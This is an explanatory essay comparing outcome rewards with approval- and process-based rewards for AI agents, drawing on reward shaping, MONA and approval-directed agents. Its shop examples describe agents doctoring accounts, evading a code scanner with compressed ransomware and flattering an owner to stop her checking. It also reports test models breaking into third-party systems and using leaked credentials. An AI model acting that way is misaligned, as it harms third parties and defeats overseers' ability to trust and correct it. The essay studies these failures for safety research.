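# Safety arguments for rewarding approved means instead of outcomes

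## What the maxim says and what the safety proposals reward instead

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, receives a number, the reward, after each action it takes. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely. Researchers have used the method to make robots walk, to beat champions at board games and, more recently, to train the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Somebody has to decide what earns the reward, and the field's standard textbook and several AI safety proposals give opposite advice on how to do so.

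The maxim comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. In section 3.2 of the second edition, they advise designers to use reward to tell an agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". Their main example is a chess-playing agent, which should get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end of the game. It should get nothing for taking the opponent's pieces or controlling the centre, although chess teachers recommend both. If captures earned reward, the agent might find a way to capture pieces but lose the game.

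Suppose a chess agent receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a designer adds 0.3 for each capture. An agent that wins quickly after three captures receives 1.9. An agent that captures twelve pieces and is then checkmated receives 2.6, so training will favour the agent that loses.

Sutton and Barto accept giving an agent knowledge of good methods. They would put it, for example, in the agent's initial behaviour or its initial estimates of how promising each position is, rather than in the reward.

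### The vocabulary, in a shop

Suppose an agent's job is to raise a shop's profit. At each step it observes a *state*: the stock on the shelves, the prices, yesterday's takings and the unread emails. It then picks an *action*, such as changing a price or ordering more tea. Its *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, and training changes this policy. The *reward* might be the profit recorded in the books at the end of each day.

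An agent that cared only about today's figure would run a shop badly, because advertising costs money now and brings customers later. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore maximizes the *return*, which adds future rewards to the present one:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts today. If an advertisement costs £100 today and brings in an extra £60 on each of the next three days, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ it contributes −100 + 54 + 48.6 + 43.7, or about £46, to the return, and the agent learns to advertise. An agent with $\gamma = 0$, which Sutton and Barto call "myopic", counts only the −100 and learns not to advertise.

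The *optimization horizon* is the number of steps whose rewards can influence the current choice during training. Discounting shortens it by giving later rewards progressively less weight. A designer can also set a fixed cutoff, so that rewards before it count in full and later ones don't count at all. With a cutoff after two days, including today, the advertisement looks like a loss of £40, but with a cutoff after three days it looks like a gain of £20. *Myopic training* sets the horizon to a single step.

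The reward described so far is an *outcome reward*, which depends on the result of the agent's actions. A *process reward* is instead given for how the agent carries out an individual step. The *overseer* who judges the step can be the shop's owner, a panel of experts, or another AI system. When the overseer rates a proposed step before seeing its result, the rating is called *approval*.

The research organisation Ought drew the same contrast in 2022 with an AI adviser for business decisions. One version learns from business returns, which pushes it towards decisions that look good in hindsight. The other learns to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has examined them with the help of AI tools. Ought treats these as the ends of a spectrum. An adviser in the middle might copy human decisions and use an opaque forecasting model only to choose among options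 that look about equally good beforehand.

### Reward hacking in one step and in several

The maxim comes with an easily overlooked condition. Sutton and Barto call it critical that the reward truly indicate what the designer wants, since the agent learns only to maximize reward. This condition is easy to meet in chess, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, that it quickly becomes harder to meet elsewhere. Even in the video game StarCraft, where winning is fairly well defined, people tend to assume unstated limits, such as a cap on how many actions a player may take per minute. For open-ended work like holding a conversation or operating a computer, nobody knows how to write down a reward that matches the whole intention.

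An agent engages in *reward hacking* when it scores highly in a way that the designer would reject if they understood it. A hack can therefore go unnoticed for as long as the designer doesn't understand how the agent earned its score.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. Their standard example is a chatbot that tells users what they already believe because users rate such answers well. In *multi-step reward hacking*, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are necessary for the high return.

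Suppose the shop stocks a few cheap kettles that leak, and customers return most of them. The agent changes the accounting program to leave out refunds, then orders a thousand more kettles. If the books were accurate, the refunds would cancel the sales. The change to the program would hide only a handful of refunds without the large order. Together, the two moves produce a large reported profit while many customers get leaking kettles.

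The split depends on what counts as a step. For Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its surroundings that it could react to. If the shop's agent submitted a complete plan for the month and the owner judged it in one go, the kettle scheme would take place within a single step.

Multi-step hacks worry safety researchers more than single-step ones. There are far more sequences of actions than single actions, so there are more possible bad strategies for an overseer to miss. Early steps can also corrupt the evidence the overseer uses to judge later ones, as the doctored books do. In an interview with Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, DeepMind paper co-author David Lindner added that over many steps an agent can drift into situations that people do not understand at all. Each move looks a little odd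 but not terrible, until the overseers trust the numerical score more than their own understanding. Lindner expects multi-step hacks to be both more severe and much harder to fix, at least if developers keep training systems over long horizons. This forecast rests mostly on intuition, but the intuition seems sound, because a judge has an easier job when inspecting one move at a time, starting from a familiar situation.

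### Means that nobody foresaw

An outcome reward doesn't depend on the method the agent uses to reach the result. This is attractive because the agent may find a better method than its designers know. The safety proposals start from the risk that the agent may also use a method nobody thought to forbid.

Farquhar and colleagues give a near-future example. Developers train an agent to make money by operating a computer, and it discovers that it can open email accounts and send out ransomware. Nobody anticipated this, but a basic scanner on outgoing code would probably catch it, and the developers could then change the reward so that sending ransomware no longer earns any. The paper calls this "patching", and it is how developers deal with most reward hacking today. But if they also train the agent against the scanner, so that it loses reward whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent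 might stop sending malicious code, or it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it and the ransomware keeps making money.

Real models have already pursued an assigned result by means their developers did not foresee. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents during security tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine, and its instructions stated that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into systems belonging to third parties. In the most serious case, a model published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. One of the systems that installed the package leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

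Anthropic's investigators found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and kept pursuing the task when doing so could cause harm. The investigators found no goals beyond the assigned task. The harm came from how the models tried to complete it.

The investigation does not establish that outcome rewards caused this, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. The biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training was not directly rewarding it. In a separate set of simulations, some models tried to escape their confinement more often than others, and the company suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking was the main reason. Filan's interview with Lindner opens by distinguishing bad behaviour that training rewarded from bad behaviour that a model arrives at although nothing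 ever rewarded it. Choosing a different reward directly addresses the first kind, but its effect on the second is much less certain.

One of Anthropic's follow-up experiments provides some evidence that rewarding restraint can change how a model treats obstacles. The company compared the released model from the most serious incident with a version trained on a broader set of alignment tasks. Some of these tasks put a legitimate obstacle in the model's way and reward it only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. The evidence is limited because the comparison used only 12 test scenarios and changed several training tasks at once.

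### What earns the reward, and how far ahead training looks

Rewarding good steps may achieve very little on its own, because it determines only what is rewarded. How far ahead training optimizes the reward is a separate choice, and discussions of "process" and "outcome" often confuse the two.

In the kettle example, suppose the owner stops using profit as the reward and instead rates each proposed step from 0 to 10. Her ratings are the agent's only reward. The agent can first either alter the accounting program or check the shelves. She does not see the purpose of the alteration and finds it slightly odd, so she gives it a 4, while checking the shelves gets a 6. The agent then proposes an order. If the books are accurate, the best order it can propose gets a 5. If the agent has altered them, the kettle looks like a bestseller with no returns, and she gives the big kettle order a 9.

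| First step | Rating | Second step | Rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the accounts | 4 | Order a thousand kettles | 9 | 13 |
| Check the shelves | 6 | Place a sensible order | 5 | 11 |

Every reward in the table is a process reward, but an agent trained to maximize its total reward over both steps will still learn to alter the accounts, because that earns 13 instead of 11. With a one-step horizon, the later reward of 9 doesn't affect the first choice, so the agent learns to take the honest step, which earns 6 instead of 4. This works even if the owner never discovers the scheme, as long as she rates its first step slightly below the honest one.

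The protection has limits. If she had rated the alteration a 7, myopic training would have favoured it too. A short horizon also doesn't correct her rating of the second step, so if the books were already wrong for some other reason, the agent would still learn to order the kettles.

Farquhar and colleagues make a general objection to process supervision as developers often practise it. If training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps, the agent learns a process that both looks good and secures a high final score, which leaves room for strategies whose faults the overseer cannot detect. If developers instead shorten the horizon but keep an outcome reward, the shop's agent has no reason to set up a long fraud, but it also has no reason to advertise.

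The main positions differ on what to reward and how far ahead training should look. Defenders of outcome rewards keep the maxim, reward the result and let training look as far ahead as the task requires. An approval-directed agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. Process-based supervision trains a system on judgements of its steps instead of measured final results, and does not by itself determine how far ahead training looks. Myopic training on approval, which the DeepMind paper develops under the name MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), limits training to the reward for the present step and leaves the foresight to the overseer. Imitation learning trains the agent to reproduce a demonstrator's actions.

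## The case for rewarding only the outcome

Designers often don't know the best way to do a task. To train a robot to escape from a maze, researchers often deduct one point for every step it spends inside, as Sutton and Barto describe in their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The researchers don't need to know the way out. If they instead reward each step along a route they know, the robot will probably learn that route, even if there is a shorter one they don't know about.

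An agent rewarded for reaching a goal can look for another route if its usual one is blocked, because the goal is still the same. Knox and Stone (2012) make this point in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, a study of agents that learn from a human trainer's rewards and punishments. An agent that has learned only which steps earn praise has no reason to look for a detour. Developers rely on similar reasoning when they train language models on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and nobody has to mark the working.

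Rewarding a method also changes what the agent is trying to do. Because its only goal is reward, the agent will keep taking a rewarded step after that step stops being useful. Suppose the shop's owner wants full shelves and rewards the agent for each shelf it checks. Checking was useful because some shelves might be empty, but the agent will keep checking shelves it filled a minute ago and put off other work to do it.

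Results can be poor proxies too. The shop's recorded profit was an outcome reward, and the agent raised it by leaving out refunds. Sutton and Barto also set an exercise about a maze robot that receives a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and never gets better at escaping. Every escape earns 1 however long it takes, so the reward doesn't encourage the robot to escape faster.

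A defender of the maxim can accept both examples. The designer can repair the maze reward by subtracting points for time taken, which is still part of the result. Rewarding methods gives the designer much more to get right. A designer who rewards ten kinds of step has to choose ten values, and each must be sensible relative to the others and to the reward for finishing, in every situation the agent might reach. This argument seems strong for mazes and chess, where the result is easy to state, and weaker for running a shop.

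### Earning the reward for progress without arriving

Rewarding steps can go wrong even when every rewarded step is a good one. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) seminar slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. On each lap it earned reward while riding towards the goal and lost nothing while riding away.

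A small example shows when this kind of farming yields more reward than finishing the task. Suppose the shop's agent prepares the weekly order. Writing a draft earns a reward of 1 because the owner approves of drafts. The agent can then send the order, which earns 4 and ends the task, or delete the draft, which earns 0 and returns the agent to the start. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the agent writes the draft and sends it, the return is

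$$1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$$

If it writes and deletes drafts forever, it earns 1 on every second step, and the return is

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26$$

The agent therefore learns to loop, and the order never goes out. Even if it had to send the order eventually, it would gain by going round the loop once first, which earns 1 + 0.81 × 4.6, or about 4.73, compared with 4.6 for sending the order without looping.

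The owner could raise the reward for sending from 4 to 5, which would make finishing worth 5.5. But the reward she needs grows with the agent's foresight. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth about 50, so sending would have to earn almost 50. With no discounting, the loop's total reward has no upper limit, so no finite reward for finishing can match it. Klassen illustrates this with a toy bicycle that would earn 100 at the goal but does better by going in circles, because each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3 and carries a penalty of only 1.

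### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of step reward that an agent cannot farm. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which can express how promising the state looks. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward on top of the ordinary one:

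$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding such rewards to guide learning is called *potential-based shaping*. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves to one with lower potential.

Suppose the owner replaces her reward of 1 for a draft with shaping. She sets the potential to 0 at the start, 1 when a draft exists, and 0 again once the order has gone out.

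| Move | Ordinary reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the draft | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Delete the draft | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |
| Send the order | 4 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 3 |

Writing and deleting a draft now adds 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0 to the return, however often the agent repeats it. Writing and sending a draft gives a return of 0.9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6. The agent would get the same return with no reward for drafts, since 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

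This works for any potential, because the shaping rewards along a path cancel almost completely. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. For a path through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

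If the final state has potential 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every path from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen adds that the value of every policy also changes by this amount, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only change that is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. Any other bonus for steps may make a worse policy optimal in some environments. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know enough about the task to check.

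If shaping doesn't change the best policy, its purpose is to help the agent find that policy sooner. An agent that gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal may wander for a long time before getting there. A good potential approximates the return still available from each state. For example, Klassen describes grid-world potentials that estimate the remaining distance to the goal or count the flags the agent has collected.

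Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a designer can get the benefit of shaping rewards without changing the reward. Many algorithms store an estimate of each action's return and revise it after each experience. Wiewiora compared a learner of this kind that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with each state's potential added to its estimates. Given the same experiences, both revise their estimates by the same amounts. If they choose actions by comparing estimates, as nearly all such learners do, they also behave identically.

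This result fits the maxim well. Sutton and Barto already recommend putting prior knowledge into the initial estimates, and for the algorithms Wiewiora studied, the one kind of step reward guaranteed not to distort the goal is equivalent to doing that.

### Why harmless guidance cannot rule out a dangerous method

Engineers like shaping because it is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, but this also means it cannot be used to forbid anything. Suppose the owner reads every draft before it goes out, and the agent finds it can skip this check by logging in to the supplier's website with her password and ordering directly. Ordering directly earns 4 on the first step, while drafting and then sending returns only 3.6 because the reward arrives a step later, so an agent trained on the outcome will use the password.

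Shaping doesn't help, however strongly the owner favours drafts. If she gives the draft a potential of 10, writing it earns 9, but sending it then earns 4 − 10 = −6, which is discounted to −5.4. The return is 9 − 5.4 = 3.6, the same as before and still less than the password's 4.

To keep the agent away from the password, the owner has to change which policy is best. The same applies to every safety proposal that works by changing the reward. The new best policy can't score higher than the old one on the original outcome reward, and it will usually score lower. Accepting this loss makes sense only if the outcome reward left out something important, such as the owner's wish to read orders before she pays for them.

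A defender of outcome rewards might reply that the owner should put that wish into the outcome reward. A penalty of more than 0.4 for using the password would be enough here. But this is the kind of patching that Farquhar and colleagues describe, and it requires someone to have foreseen that the password could be used.

The owner could instead give a fixed bonus for the draft, which doesn't require her to foresee the password. Any bonus above 0.4 makes drafting and sending better than using the password, and any bonus below about 0.84 keeps it better than the loop of writing and deleting drafts. At 0.6, drafting and sending returns 4.2, the password 4, and the loop about 3.2. But she has to know roughly how much the unknown method returns. If the password returned 5 instead of 4, she would need a bonus above 1.4, which would send the agent back to the loop.

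The theorem concerns the best policy, and real training may stop before the agent finds it. Wiewiora notes that starting estimates strongly affect how quickly an agent reaches a goal. Shaping could therefore lead the agent to settle on drafts before it tries the password. This would offer some protection in practice, but only if the agent didn't explore much, and the protection would weaken as training became more thorough.

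### What people mean when they reward a step

The loop and the bicycle both depend on an agent that adds up rewards over a long future. With a discount factor of 0, the agent in the first version of the example finishes the job. It writes a draft because writing earns 1 and waiting earns 0, then sends the draft because sending earns 4 and deleting earns 0. The 1 it could earn by writing another draft after deleting has no effect, because that reward comes later. Any discount factor below about 0.88 would work with these rewards, but 0 works whenever sending earns more than deleting.

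Knox and Stone argue that agents learning from human trainers should use a short horizon because people tend to give more reward than punishment. In records of 46 people training agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more reward than punishment overall, and the other gave equal amounts. Some Tetris agents could barely clear a line, and their trainers still mostly rewarded them. An agent can therefore often find a circuit of moves that earns a net reward each time around. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits problem*.

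Knox and Stone tested the idea with the hill-climbing car, which must rock back and forth between two slopes to reach the top of one. From earlier training sessions they built 19 models, each predicting how one trainer would reward any action. They then trained new agents on these predictions with different discount factors. With no discounting (a discount factor of 1), none of the agents reached the top within the 400 steps allowed. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agents for 18 of the 19 models did. Every model's agent nevertheless collected more predicted reward with no discounting than with a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the undiscounted agents, and all five were going round in circuits.

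The original trainers taught agents that maximized only immediate reward, and they may have adapted to that. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which 42 people each taught an agent to cross a small grid, and the agent used one of five discount factors during the training. Agents with a discount factor of 0 succeeded most often, and success fell steadily as the factor rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was clear despite the small groups, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily have been chance. The rewards from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one circuit that an agent with no discounting would have exploited.

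The argument depends on these being short tasks with a definite end. Reaching the goal stops the praise, so an agent that values future praise has a reason not to reach it. Knox and Stone leave open whether a long horizon would work as badly in tasks that continue indefinitely, such as running a shop.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, found that trainers mostly don't notice the circling and change their rewards. Participants taught virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without stepping on a garden. In the first experiment, they rated single moves by separate dogs on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Of the 39 participants, 36 created at least one loop that would reward a dog for never going inside.

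In a later experiment, 180 people each trained one learning program over ten simulated days. Some programs tried to maximize their rewards, while others treated each reward as evidence about which action the teacher considered correct. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the programs that treated rewards as evidence learned reliably to enter the house. The others wandered along the path collecting rewards, and their teachers did not reduce the rewards for those steps. Ho and colleagues found that the better a program was at maximizing reward, the harder it was to train.

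Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward mainly to communicate. A teacher who gives a dog a treat for a step along the path means "that was the right move" and does not expect the dog to add up treats. If they are right, the farming argument is an objection to summing human ratings over time, and does not settle whether a designer should collect them at all. An agent with a discount factor of 0 treats each rating roughly as the teacher meant it, as a judgement of one action.

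Human ratings are not always clear messages, though. When Ho and colleagues grouped participants by their patterns of feedback, 15 of the 39 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, but another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. With a teacher like that, an agent that took the highest-rated step could wander back and forth, even if its horizon were very short. A defender of the maxim can also cite the study's simulations, in which artificial teachers that mainly rewarded arrival, and punished stepping into the garden or walking backwards, eventually taught every type of learner the whole task. People could in principle learn to give rewards this way, although the participants showed little sign of doing so.

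A short horizon also does little to prevent a bad method that earns reward immediately. Even with a discount factor of 0, the agent with the password uses it, because ordering directly earns 4 and writing a draft earns 1. To prevent this, the owner has to replace the reward for the order with her own rating of each step, and rate using her password below writing a draft.

She must then supply the foresight that the agent lacks. Shaping rewards can do this in principle. In the version without the password, suppose she sets each state's potential to the best return available from it, which is 3.6 at the start and 4 once a draft exists. She calculates the shaping rewards with a discount factor of 0.9, but trains the agent only on its immediate reward. Writing the draft and sending it now each earn a total of 0, while deleting the draft earns −0.76 and waiting at the start earns −0.36. The agent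 makes the best choice every time by looking only one step ahead, because the owner has already worked out where each step leads.

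## Approval-directed agents

In December 2014, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings, proposed building advanced AI that relies on its overseer's foresight instead of its own. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating.

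Christiano contrasts approval-directed behaviour with goal-directed behaviour, in which an agent does whatever it predicts will best bring about some result. A goal-directed chess program looks for moves that win, while Arthur looks for moves that Hugh would think good after studying the position, which may be less likely to win.

According to the essay, Arthur's decisions are only as good as the weaker of his and Hugh's abilities allows. If Arthur finds a brilliant move that Hugh would never appreciate, he doesn't play it because it gets a low rating. He also doesn't play a move Hugh would love if he can't tell that Hugh would love it.

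Christiano gives several reasons for Hugh to use Arthur instead of doing the job himself. Hugh doesn't normally have to rate anything, because Arthur acts on a prediction of his ratings, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. The imagined Hugh whose ratings Arthur predicts can also spend far longer on each decision than the real Hugh could, with the help of powerful computers, assistants and even hindsight. And he can judge smaller decisions than a person normally would. In chess, for example, he might rate each choice of which line of play to examine next instead of rating finished moves. If Arthur makes billions of such choices a second, each based on a prediction of how Hugh would rate it after careful thought, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.

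Arthur is therefore limited by the ability of an idealized Hugh, which is much greater than the real Hugh's. But Arthur's prediction becomes harder, because nobody can collect examples of what Hugh would say after a year of thought with a hundred assistants. Very long reflection might also change Hugh. Christiano worries that Hugh could come to care less about the real world, or convince himself that he lives in a simulation, and suggests asking only what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions.

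How Arthur makes the prediction depends on the technology. In Christiano's easiest case, Arthur contains a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. Arthur uses it to predict how Hugh would rate each action, from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. In the hardest case, Arthur has only examples. Hugh occasionally rates an action, and Arthur learns from these ratings to predict the ones Hugh hasn't given. Christiano thought this version was promising but would not have used it where the stakes were high.

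### The bridge

A careless rating rule can make Arthur reckless even if Hugh has excellent judgement. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He also thinks that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Hugh's rule is to give the best action a rating of 1 and every other action 0. If the bridge is sound, the best action is to cross, and if it isn't, the best action is to stay put. Arthur's expected ratings are

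$$\text{cross: } 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99$$

$$\text{stay: } 0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$$

so he drives across. The rule pays Arthur for being right as often as possible and takes no account of how bad it is to be wrong. It also discourages him from asking. If Arthur could phone Hugh first, the call would earn 0 whatever the state of the bridge, because to someone who already knows the answer a phone call is never the best action.

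Christiano offers two remedies and thinks Hugh should probably use both. One is to rate actions by what Arthur knew when he acted. Hugh rates crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe, so if a 1% risk remains, staying gets a rating of 1 and crossing gets 0. This is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities he is considering.

The other remedy is to make the ratings reflect how good or bad each result would be. Suppose Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, and some rating $r$ for staying put. The expected rating for crossing is still 0.99, so Arthur stays only if $r$ is above 0.99. At 0.999 he stays, and a collapse then counts as about a thousand times as bad as a needless detour, which seems about right or even a little low. But the expected ratings of the two options now differ by only 0.009, so a small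 error in Arthur's prediction of Hugh's ratings could reverse the choice.

The problem arises because Hugh knows more than Arthur. Christiano deliberately let the imagined Hugh have extra knowledge so that he could judge better. But with full hindsight, Hugh would in effect be rating results, which is one way approval can become more like an outcome reward.

### What happens when the designer gets something wrong

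Much of Christiano's case concerns mistakes. Suppose Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals after a glance. Arthur would do sloppy work, because that is what Hugh would approve of. Hugh would soon notice, unless he had also approved of actions that concealed the mistake. An agent with a badly specified goal, by contrast, might pursue it energetically and hide the problem, since its designers would stop it if they knew. Similarly, if Arthur misunderstands Hugh in some simple way, Christiano expects Arthur to be inert, whereas the equivalent mistake about a goal could produce a hostile agent.

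Christiano later added a reason to expect this. Even someone with a very vague understanding of humans can guess that they would not approve of being killed. Many inaccurate models of Hugh would therefore correctly predict that he disapproves of the worst actions, and most of them would also predict that he approves of being asked what to do. An error would have to be large or unusual to cause disaster.

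A designer might mean to make Hugh the overseer but accidentally specify another intelligent agent with its own aims. That agent would have a reason to approve only of actions that look sensible to Hugh, because Hugh would replace it if he noticed the mistake. Christiano considers this unlikely, since a failed attempt to describe Hugh will probably not describe a different person of similar intelligence. The version of Arthur that learns from examples is more vulnerable to having the wrong overseer, because somebody else might get hold of the rating form. If Arthur expects fraudulent ratings, he might even act on them before they arrive. A more ordinary worry is that an agent looking for the highest rating will tend to find actions that Hugh overrates. How serious this is depends on how competent Hugh is.

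Approval-direction also leaves more decisions open. The designer of a goal-directed agent has to settle its goal in advance, and perhaps also its theory of rational choice and its initial beliefs, and the agent may never correct a mistake in any of these by itself. With an approval-directed agent, Hugh doesn't need to decide how to handle an unforeseen situation until it arises. Arthur can also change his own reasoning, and even his overseer, if Hugh would approve of the change. A goal-directed agent will generally try to keep its goal, whereas Hugh can decide whether Arthur remains approval-directed.

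This openness protects against the designer's mistakes, but it relies on Hugh to make few of his own. If Hugh approves a worse overseer, Arthur will return to the previous one only if the new one approves. Christiano's answer is to change the overseer gradually, because small changes are easier to predict and earlier assistants can help with each one.

Christiano also expects approval to scale gradually. An overseer who judges outcomes may eventually have to evaluate the whole future, which would take an extremely intelligent overseer from the start. If the overseer judges actions instead, a simple overseer can begin with a simple agent. The agent, Arthur, can then advise the overseer, Hugh, on how to judge, or become the overseer of a more powerful successor. According to the essay, this requires only that simple overseers approve of moving to stronger ones and can recognize an improvement.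 Those requirements are demanding, although judging an improvement does seem easier than judging the whole future.

About a year later, Christiano gave an example of why actions should be easier to judge than outcomes. An AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer must find out where the diamond is to evaluate the outcome, but can evaluate the choice just by working out which box is more likely to contain it, given what the AI knows and how long it has to think. An overseer can therefore be wrong about where the diamond is and still rate the AI correctly, much as Hugh can correct his ratings at the bridge by considering only what Arthur knew.

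Arthur may still need goals internally. To predict Hugh, he might carry out a calculation *because* it will help the prediction, which is goal-directed behaviour. Christiano replies that approval could govern the internal steps as well, so that Arthur would do the calculation because Hugh would approve of doing it. Such an agent would not search for actions that Hugh overrates, since Hugh wouldn't approve of the search. Christiano wrote that the feasibility of this approach was probably the most important question to follow up.

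The question is especially pressing when developers produce systems by search, keeping whatever scores well on tests, because they control the scores but have little control over what goes on inside the system. An agent that earns approval in the tests may not seek approval anywhere else. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people don't reliably try to leave as many as possible. In 2014 Christiano thought approval-directed agents would be difficult to obtain this way. He later thought it was probably possible, and made it a priority either to show how or to identify the exact obstacles.

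### Approval later and approval now

An agent that tries to please its overseer may decide that the easiest way is to change the overseer. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski (2018) examines this danger by comparing three kinds of agent. Demski writes that standard reinforcement learning agents predict the reward they will receive and take actions that make it large. They therefore have an incentive to *wirehead*, which means taking over whatever delivers the reward. Punishing each known trick doesn't solve this, because the agent keeps getting smarter while the list of punished tricks stays the same.

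An *observation-utility agent* avoids this by scoring plans with its current utility function, which assigns each possible result a number for how desirable it is. Suppose a program on the shop's computer scores the agent by profit, and the agent could edit the program to print a million. A standard agent predicts a score of a million and makes the edit. An observation-utility agent predicts the state of the shop after the edit and scores it with the unedited program. The edit wouldn't raise the shop's profit, so it wouldn't raise this score.

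Suppose an agent judges possible futures with its current scoring program, which scores it by how satisfied its owner is at the end of the month. The agent gains nothing by editing the program, but it can gain by changing the owner, because the current program gives full marks to a future in which she has become satisfied with anything. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading. An approval-directed agent avoids this problem by asking the overseer, as she is now, to approve each individual action.

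| Plan | Her satisfaction at the end of the month | Her rating of the plan today |
|---|---|---|
| Process returns faster | 7 | 8 |
| Send flattering reports until she stops checking | 10 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes future approval sends the reports, while an agent guided by present approval speeds up the returns. The second agent avoids sending the reports even if the owner would fall for the flattery, as long as she dislikes that plan when somebody describes it to her beforehand.

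Demski leaves two problems with approval-directed agents unsolved. The agent has to use a learned model of the human's judgement, and someone has to check whether that model can be trusted. The agent must also compete with systems that plan ahead, and planning ahead has obvious advantages.

### Pride as a working example

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs modelled on the human brain, returned to both problems in March 2026. He rejects *iterated distillation and amplification*, the training schemes that Christiano developed after the 2014 essay. In these schemes, a person works on hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI, a new AI learns to reproduce the results with less computation, and the process repeats. Byrnes doesn't think such systems would become powerful enough to matter much. But he thinks approval-directed agents may be a sound idea without these schemes, because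 people already seem to be directed by approval when they act out of pride.

Byrnes imagines a man named Alex who admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's good opinion and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. Even if Alex is sure the trick would work, the plan repels him as soon as he thinks of it, because the Hugh he imagines is appalled by it now, whatever the real Hugh would say later. This imagined Hugh plays the same role as the owner's present rating in the table. Byrnes attributes Alex's reaction to "Approval Reward", a hypothetical innate part of the brain's reward system that gives Alex a small burst of pleasure when he sees himself as the kind of person Hugh would admire.

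If this is right, an agent can be generally intelligent and still let present approval steer its plans. That is useful to know, because the design might have worked only in theory. But it is little evidence that such an agent would be reliable. Byrnes concedes that Alex may deceive Hugh anyway, and that people are at best a heavily qualified proof that safe, brain-like AI is possible. For Byrnes's purposes, it is enough that some people sometimes act this way, because researchers can then study how the brain produces this behavior.

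Byrnes restates Demski's two problems in a harder form and solves neither. A real person can't inspect an AI's plans one by one, because a capable system might evaluate billions or trillions of them in terms that only it uses. The system therefore needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and nobody knows what will happen when the substitute's judgments diverge from the real person's. A reader of Byrnes's post made a similar point about pride, arguing that nothing corrects the approval people imagine if it drifts away from what is good.

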